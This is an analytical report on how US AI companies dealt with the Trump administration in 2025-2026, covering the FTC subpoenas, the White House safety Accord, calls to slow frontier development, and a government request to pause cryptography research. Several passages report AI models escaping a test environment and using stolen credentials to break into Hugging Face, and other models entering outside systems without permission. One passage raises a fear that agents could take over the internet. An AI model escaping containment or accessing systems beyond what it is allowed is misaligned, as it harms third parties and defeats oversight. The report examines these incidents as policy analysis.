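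The FTC's 2026 investigation treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. News of it broke on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed the Accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The agency had begun investigating that summer, and its probe also covers other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

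On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to compel executives to testify. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so the legal question is probably whether the companies misled their customers about safety. On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, and the company's friends in Washington could do nothing about that suit.

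Trump could at least have tried to shield OpenAI and Meta from the FTC, so the agency's independence doesn't explain why it gave them so little help. He had removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Trump may have thought it unwise to be seen protecting AI companies just before an election, when voters were worried about them. Antitrust action against large technology companies is also popular with many of his supporters, who remember the social media suspensions. But a subpoena is only a request for evidence, and the FTC may yet treat one company more leniently than the other when it decides whether to sue.

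### Business gains and safety policy

Many of the largest benefits went to both friends and critics of the administration. The budget law of July 2025 let companies deduct the cost of equipment and domestic research immediately, which is worth billions to companies building data centres. In the same month, Trump ordered faster permits for data centres. Anthropic could use both policies. In December 2025 it was also among the 24 companies that signed agreements to support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in science. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed too, but the list in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) does not include Meta.

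The gains that did depend on good relations were narrower, and all were commercial. They include OpenAI's protection from Musk and perhaps the chip licences for the Gulf. A company that worries about catastrophic risk might still want them if it thinks being richer will give it more say later. That reasoning holds only if the company later uses its position to ask for something the administration does not want to give.

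Before September 2026, it is hard to find cases in which these companies used their access for the public's benefit at some risk to themselves. Altman said publicly that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. That took some nerve because OpenAI was a new contractor, but the designation stayed. OpenAI's written objection to the GPT-5.6 process served the company's interests as well as the public's. OpenAI now supports mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models, and by July 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Google had each proposed a body to set safety standards. These proposals carried little risk because Mythos had already alarmed the White House and the administration was reviewing models anyway.

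The companies took bigger political risks over other issues than over catastrophic AI risk. Even after Trump's own party rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in the Senate, the industry kept using up money and goodwill to push for preemption. Altman or Hassabis may have raised catastrophic risk with officials many times in private, where outsiders can't see it, but there is no sign that any of the five companies risked a contract, a licence or a friendship over it.

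### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI has the strongest claim to have turned good relations into safety policy. Its supporters could argue that the administration took office believing AI safety was a Democratic cause and a trick by large companies. They could say that OpenAI was able to change that view because its president was funding Trump's political operation and its chief executive had stood beside Trump at Stargate's launch, while Anthropic could not because many officials already regarded it as an enemy. On this argument, when OpenAI said in March 2025 that it would welcome voluntary testing of its models by a single federal body, officials could accept the idea without seeming to give in to their critics.

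The policy that emerged looks a lot like that request. CAISI survived, and three more companies agreed to its tests in May 2026. The executive order of 2 June relied on companies' consent. Three weeks later, OpenAI showed that consent could work by helping officials test GPT-5.6 and delaying a valuable product without a court fight. It later agreed to the White House's August framework too. If both leading companies had resisted in June, officials might have concluded that voluntary review was useless and relied on export controls, or opponents of regulation might have used the deadlock to end the policy.

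This account is plausible, and its strongest point is about June, when some company had to go first under the new order and a cooperative one made that easier. But the administration disliked regulation and suddenly feared cyberattacks, which is a simpler explanation for the rest. It would probably have chosen voluntary testing whatever OpenAI had proposed. Anthropic had also asked for the testing body to survive, and its model was the one that alarmed officials.

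OpenAI's money is even harder to connect to the June order. No public account of how officials wrote the order mentions Brockman's donations, and the super PAC he helped fund spent the same spring attacking a New York legislator for writing a safety law. The company's technical help would have been just as useful without the $25 million. This assessment could change if evidence from the drafting showed, for instance, that officials had meant to leave testing out until Altman persuaded them to include it, or that they trusted OpenAI's warnings about Mythos-like models after ignoring Anthropic's. OpenAI probably made voluntary testing easier to carry out, but there is little reason to think the administration would have left testing out without the company's help.

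## Did the White House accord of September 2026 reward cooperation?

By September 2026 Anthropic was winning back some of the administration's goodwill, which its rivals had kept. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared the company "back on the right side" in an interview and explained, "They've done what we asked." When Axios asked whether he trusted Dario Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic." Curi gives much of the credit to another co-founder, Tom Brown, who helped repair the relationship in several conversations with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

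On 2 September Lutnick introduced Brown to G20 ministers in North Carolina. Brown said he loved a recent Trump post promoting data centres as a source of prosperity. He may well have meant it, since Anthropic needs data centres, but his praise was warmer than Amodei's usually was. By Lutnick's account, Anthropic had regained favour by changing its own conduct rather than what officials wanted.

### The call for a slowdown

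Ten days later Amodei made a request that Trump did not want to grant. Staff across the industry had already made a more cautious one on 28 July, when they published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

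The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Such tools could let companies verify that their rivals were slowing down too, which none can easily do now. Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the government had spent the previous two months restricting new models under few published rules.

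The staff were also reacting to a break-in in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand it. The Hugging Face break-in had also convinced him that a more capable but equally badly behaved group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

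His plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though some of that coordination is legally difficult without government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, without waiting for its rivals.

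Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Their support made it easier for each company to believe the others might hold back too, though none had yet given up anything by agreeing.

On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance expressed caution, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House.

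On 27 September, Trump and Amodei had dinner. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that Amodei was calling for safeguards the president had rejected. Anthropic had never had better access, and two days later Amodei returned to the White House to sign a document.

### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and one page of signatures. Its name comes from an order Trump issued the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House announced. Besides Trump and Amodei, the signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk. Musk's company appears in news reports as xAI, SpaceX or SpaceXAI because SpaceX had bought xAI in February. Microsoft did not sign.

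Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
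3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's design resembles the system that listed American companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee on the board. In finance, however, the law requires the outside audit, public standards define what the auditor must check, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Under the Accord, the companies meet among themselves to set the standards, and each hires its own auditor. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if they are too weak to catch a dangerous model.

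The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The FTC might still bring a deceptive-practices case against a company that breaks its commitments, but that would be indirect enforcement, and the commitments are general and only one page long.

### How much of it was new?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already promised most of what is in the accord. In 2023 all three told the Biden White House that they would test new models internally and externally before release. OpenAI has had an independent safety committee on its board since 2024. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and Google has published its own framework for dangerous capabilities. All three had also agreed to let CAISI test their models. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan,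 2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 to turn recent and pending state laws into a federal framework.

The Accord probably meant more change for the other signers. Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI in May, so its promise to hire an outside auditor was a real change, at least on paper. The Accord also covers training, while most earlier testing agreements focused on the period just before release. Covering training matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research system.

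The Accord gave Amodei much less than he had asked for in September. The table's last column shows the proposals he made two months later.

| | September call | The Accord | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company | An external auditor or evaluator | Independent audits and embedded evaluators, required by law |
| Pace | Limits on unchecked progress | None | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next |
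| Government's part | Support for coordination between companies | Laws or regulations, perhaps later | Power to block training or release |
| China | An attempt at coordination | None | Not among the five principles |

In November Amodei wrote that the Accord had "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his plan for embedded evaluators, which is a generous description. An embedded evaluator is there every week, can examine a training run in progress, and may learn things managers would rather keep quiet, whereas an auditor might visit once a year and see what the company has prepared. The Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows companies to choose the closer form of scrutiny but does not require it.

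Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported three days after the signing (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded them. A hotline is a small part of the global coordination he wanted, though it may be more useful than anything in the Accord if another group of agents escapes.

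### Why did both sides sign?

Supporters of cooperation can make a decent case that it worked. In mid-September the president was calling limits on AI a conspiracy, and by the end of the month he had signed a text about monitoring the alignment of models and paying outsiders to check. The companies could not have got that by denouncing him. In June, Amodei would probably not have been included in the talks, and it took Brown's diplomacy and Anthropic's concessions to change that.

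But Trump gave up very little, and his tone changed more than his policy. He had objected to regulation and a slowdown, and the Accord contained neither. His administration had already accepted voluntary testing in its June order. At the White House that day, Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

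The Accord did not favour the companies that had cooperated most. Brockman, a major donor to Trump's political fund, signed the same commitments as Amodei, whom Trump's allies had recently targeted. Microsoft did not sign, and nobody has reported that it suffered as a result. Signing did not spare companies from government action either. Anthropic's remaining Pentagon designation stayed in place, and the FTC later subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

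A less flattering interpretation is that the companies endorsed self-regulation when they should have been demanding legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the Accord formalised industry self-regulation as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Speaker Johnson joined the executives on the White House driveway, where they stood behind Trump for about half an hour while he answered questions. The picture was very useful to a president who wanted to show that no law was necessary, and Amodei's presence made it more convincing.

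The companies did leave room for legislation. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". In June he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Someone who thinks Congress is that slow might reasonably accept a weak promise now and keep asking for a law. The Accord probably did not delay one that autumn, since AI bills were already stuck in Congress and the election was five weeks away. It was more likely to cause delay the following year, when a new Congress might hear that the industry had already solved the problem.

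Incidents and public pressure explain the timing better than either of these accounts. The promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is oddly specific for a one-page pact, and was probably included because models had just done this. Besides OpenAI's break-in, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

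Voters were worried too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Republicans also faced local anger about data centres. Speaking of Congress, the Democratic senator Mark Warner had told the Associated Press that month, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The White House also seems to have acted largely in response to alarm.

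Pressure from worried voters alone doesn't explain the Accord's form. Trump could have responded with a speech, a commission or a lawsuit against OpenAI. Instead he signed a plan for audits and board committees, which the leading companies already knew how to carry out and could accept without much difficulty. Their influence was probably on the plan's contents, as with the June order, and came partly from practices they had developed over several years. There is no sign that donations or a warm relationship with the administration added much to that influence.

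### Asking for a law

The executives' warnings irritated people in Washington. In October, Axios reported on the complaint that AI executives had become a liability, in *Washington's message to AI execs: please shut up*. This was a problem for the theory that access leads to influence, because executives may have to stop warning the public to keep the friendship of politicians who need voters to feel calm about AI, and those politicians then have no reason to act. After the Republicans lost the midterms, the companies became more outspoken.

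On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models as a group. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that people had time to learn how the model behaves before it influences its successor. Most existing safeguards apply when a model reaches the public. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and suggested that the government be able to block training as well as releases.

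He offered some voluntary steps as a demonstration. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that it also adopted a 14-day version of the speed limit. That is far short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, presumably because Anthropic does not want to fall behind rivals that do not wait at all.

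Within hours, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argued in a memo for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected these statements in *AI leaders beg* and observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement".

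Brockman, who had helped fund Trump's political operation, was now publicly asking for limits that Trump had ruled out, a notable change for OpenAI. If donations buy influence on safety, the effect should be visible now, though a few days is too short for a fair test. Brockman had also funded Leading the Future's campaigns against stricter rules, so politicians could reasonably wonder which of his positions to believe.

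Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, this time citing the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use. He thought their makers could not absorb the plan's fixed costs as easily as a big lab with a single family of models. The objection is weaker against the speed limit, which would most restrict the companies that advance fastest and would not affect a business that adapts someone else's model for its own staff. Safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and change, so they might not want to exempt all small models.

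Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article for the conservative magazine *National Review*, found that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The other companies' statements give a somewhat different impression, but their leaders endorsed limits of their own or a general principle, and none of the statements that VandeHei and Allen collected adopts Amodei's five-part plan. A government that wanted to delay could easily reply that the industry has not agreed on what it wants.

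### Are the companies keeping their promises?

The Accord had no timetable for its first nine weeks. The White House published one after the signers met on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who had run the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC.

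By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that the companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. That wording would let a company miss the meeting without breaking its promise.

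None of these deadlines had passed when Stan (2026) reviewed them on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

The first deadline should be easy for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams and work with outside evaluators. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX may have more to do. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the announcements due by 31 December name the companies' auditors and describe what access the auditors will get.

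## How much independence did the companies give up?

The companies gave up little independence by signing the Accord, because they will write its standards and choose its auditors themselves. Signs of a larger loss would be opinions they stopped voicing, safety limits they dropped, people they hired to please officials, and government requests they felt unable to refuse.

### What they stopped saying

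OpenAI dropped its position on chip exports, at least for a while. In March 2025 it supported export limits on advanced chips, but by October 2026 aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that it no longer pushed for controls on sales to China. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint that "silence is doing Nvidia's work for it". In November, within two weeks of the Republicans' defeat in the midterms, OpenAI was backing a congressional push against China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026).

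The timing is consistent with OpenAI speaking more freely once the president's party was weaker, but there are other explanations. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with its supplier. Politico's report may also have embarrassed it into speaking up.

Anthropic argued for chip controls before, during and after its quarrels with the White House. In October 2026, Amodei told Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, that this support was among the choices that had cost the company money. He did not withdraw his warnings about jobs either. In the message that leaked in March 2026, he told staff that honesty about job losses was one reason officials disliked the company.

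Anthropic has mostly asked for more regulation over time. In March 2025 it wanted the government to encourage companies to share information about testing, and by November 2026 Amodei wanted a law that would let officials block training. The exception is the draft bill that leaked in October 2026. It would have displaced laws in New York and Illinois, as well as the similar SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed at some political risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could have certified themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model.

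Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. If he is right, the June export controls made Anthropic more reluctant to ask for strong government powers. Anthropic would then have lost independence because the administration punished it, rather than because the two were on friendly terms.

But Anthropic had already been willing to trade away state laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied that since 2024 the company had accepted preemption only in return for "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz thought the draft did not meet that condition. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates, one of them "viscerally angry", won a promise of revisions within days. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was publicly asking for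 much stronger powers, so if fear of the government had kept the company quiet, it did not do so for long.

Amodei's tone has changed more than his positions. The Facebook post in which he reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" is gone. By October 2025 he was listing the points on which he agreed with the administration. Kahn reported that in June 2026 Amodei took part in some early calls about Fable, then left the talks to colleagues.

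Google, Microsoft and Meta are harder to assess, because they had said little publicly about catastrophic risk that they could later take back. Musk had said a great deal about it, yet he made no known request for safety rules while in government. That is hard to attribute to pressure from the administration, since he was part of it.

### Safety limits and military work

Several of the companies' best-known retreats from safety limits came before Trump returned to office.

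| Date | Change | President |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | Biden |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens the exception to its pause commitment | Biden |
| November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defence agencies | Biden |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge against weapons work | Trump |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Trump |
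| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Trump |
| February 2026 | OpenAI and xAI accept any-lawful-use terms | Trump |

According to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The four joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Mistral is French and has little reason to please Trump, so demand from armed forces probably explains much of the shift.

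Google's timing looks the most suspicious. It dropped its pledge about two weeks after the inauguration, while it faced two federal antitrust cases and a lawsuit from Trump. But the pledge would have been hard to reconcile with the classified work Google took on in 2026, so the company would probably have dropped it eventually under any president who offered that work.

When OpenAI removed its broader ban on military use in 2024, it kept a ban on developing weapons. Its later Pentagon contract went further, permitting any military use allowed by the law and the department's own policy. Trump's officials wrote the demand that companies permit any lawful use, so this concession is easier to connect to the administration than the earlier ones.

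Closeness to Trump is a poor guide to a company's overall safety record. Meta and xAI both worked hard to be on good terms with the president, but in the institute's index Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and got a failing grade.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

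Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and turned some of its own future obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that the company did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic also added a list of safety goals, which it called "no hard commitments", and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

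Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The second was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting this would trigger expensive protections or a pause. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

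The Pentagon dispute probably didn't cause Anthropic to remove its pause commitment. Hegseth wanted the company to drop restrictions on the military's use of Claude, which were in its contract and usage policy. Removing the pause commitment didn't loosen those restrictions, and two days later Anthropic refused to drop them. Anthropic had also been weakening the commitment for some time. At first it could loosen the commitment only in an "extreme emergency", but from October 2024 it could do so whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

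Even if no official ever mentioned the commitment, the White House indirectly helped create the conditions in which Anthropic gave it up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explained that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". A law that bound every developer would have made it much easier for Anthropic to pause, and the administration had spent a year opposing such laws.

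Anthropic's choices that week are easier to understand by comparing what it stood to lose. It was willing to oppose the Pentagon alone over a contract worth a small share of its revenue, but not to pause alone, because it could have lost its position among the leading developers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further.

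Outsiders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They make a good point about honesty, but a public promise also gives managers a reason to refuse when investors, customers or officials want a model sooner, and Anthropic's managers no longer have that reason. The company revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

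In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, though no pledge required it to. The delay shows that the company can still slow down when it chooses to, but six weeks is short enough that this is limited evidence.

### Lawyers, lobbyists and Republican hires

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic moved its legal work from Skadden and Latham & Watkins, two large firms that had reached settlements with Trump. Kahn writes that Amodei reportedly told staff he would not work with firms that caved in to what he saw as an assault on the rule of law. The decision was one of Anthropic's most independent acts, though it was unrelated to AI. Few companies did anything similar, although Microsoft moved some work for what looked like the same reason.

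A year later the company was spending heavily on people who could talk to Republicans. It hired Ballard Partners after the Pentagon dispute. It brought in Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, and Mary Croghan, who had worked in its Office of Cabinet Affairs. Cimino had worked for the Republican staff of a House committee. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, joined the company's national security advisory board. Sarah Heck, the head of policy who helped lead the June negotiations, had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, though she was a career diplomat before that.

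Not all of this was a reaction to the Pentagon. Croghan was already lobbying for Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which covers spending up to the end of 2025. The company also paid firms aligned with each party. Its lobbying spending rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. The newspaper links this 511% increase to Trump's second term, but the starting figure comes from a year before he took office. Spending also fell slightly in late 2025, from $1.18 million in the previous quarter, while Sacks was attacking the company. It rose more sharply afterwards, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

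These hires count as accommodation, since Anthropic probably chose some of them partly for their politics, but there is little sign that they made the company less independent. While building this team, Anthropic pursued its lawsuits against the Pentagon, kept funding candidates who wanted stricter rules, and asked for a law that Trump opposed. Meta, by contrast, also changed its products when it made political appointments.

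Anthropic also did not screen everyone for their politics. During the Fable dispute, it asked Katie Moussouris, a respected security expert, to examine the reported flaw. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, mocked the choice because her X profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. Kahn considers the choice unwise, but it suggests that Anthropic was still choosing people for their expertise.

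### A government stake

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company before a likely share sale. Kahn writes that other leading AI companies would also be asked to contribute, and that the shares might go into a fund like the one Alaska uses to share its oil wealth with residents. Altman argued that public ownership would spread the benefits of AI and make voters less hostile to it. Kahn sees other motives too, since the deal could strengthen OpenAI's relationship with this and later administrations and might head off a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to take as much as 50%.

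A government stake could tie a company to the government far more closely than any contract so far. At a market value of $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's in late November, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or 250 times the ceiling on each company's 2025 Pentagon agreement. A 5% shareholder can't normally control a company, but the government would profit when the company did well, which could make officials slower to block a profitable model or more eager to hold back a competitor. The company would also have a powerful shareholder to keep happy.

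The risk to a company's independence would depend largely on who voted the shares and whether they could sell them. An independent fund with no vote would pose far less risk than a holding the president could direct. Anthropic has also made a 5% stock gift, to a public benefit fund, and Amodei counts it among the company's costly choices. Neither example yet shows a company giving up control of a decision, and OpenAI's idea was still only under discussion when Kahn wrote.

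### The cryptography request

Later in 2026 the government asked the companies to stop a line of research. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had told the government. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time, and the models had found ways to make some of them easier. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google reported similar but lesser progress, and that officials feared China might steal the work.

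The National Security Agency then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The New York Times* first reported the request on 3 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the agency was also considering tighter restrictions.

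The companies answered indirectly on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that did not mention the request or announce a pause. They called testing their models for such weaknesses "best practice in cryptography" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two companies, which had rarely defended each other, were in effect politely disagreeing with the NSA in public.

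They also accepted a good deal of control. They had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exact timelines. A responsible company might do this without being asked, because publishing the methods could help criminals and foreign governments. The disagreement apparently did not anger the White House, which circulated the statement approvingly. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

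More importantly for independence, VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem smartly. If he is right about the models, the companies have already lost some control over their releases, and outsiders cannot tell how often this has happened. Friendship with Trump seems to have made little difference here, since the NSA asked the same thing of OpenAI and Anthropic.

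### What lets a company refuse

Revenue from outside government protected Anthropic when it lost its Pentagon contract. That revenue did not protect it in June, when an export order cut off all its customers from its best models at once. Courts restored part of what Anthropic had lost through the Pentagon's measures, but only in one of two cases. Companies would also struggle to challenge informal requests in court, such as those about cryptography or the release of GPT-5.6.

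Employees and customers can punish a company for a concession, as they did OpenAI after its Pentagon deal. Their pressure helps less when a company cannot legally refuse an order. They also want different things, and a business that has built its software on Claude may care more about uninterrupted service than about a stand on principle.

Anthropic's ownership structure gives its leaders unusual freedom from shareholders. According to Fortune's account of the company's October filing, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. An investor who wants Amodei to flatter the president can sell shares but can't replace him. Shareholders also couldn't stop the founders from giving way to the administration.

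### Do rivals constrain the companies more than Trump does?

Some critics think these companies are constrained by competition rather than by the White House. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signers included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded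 a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the announcement accompanying the statement, points to the gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. It also accuses the company of dropping its commitment to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The statement itself does not mention Trump, the Pentagon or any donation. Its signers say Anthropic weakened its own limits because it wanted to win.

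In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei had made a fuller case in his October reply to Calvin, arguing that a company can raise the industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier, and that Anthropic's costly choices outweighed the ones Calvin had criticised. His examples included strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. He admitted some mistakes, and agreed that one thing Anthropic could have handled better was a comment, made after the Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

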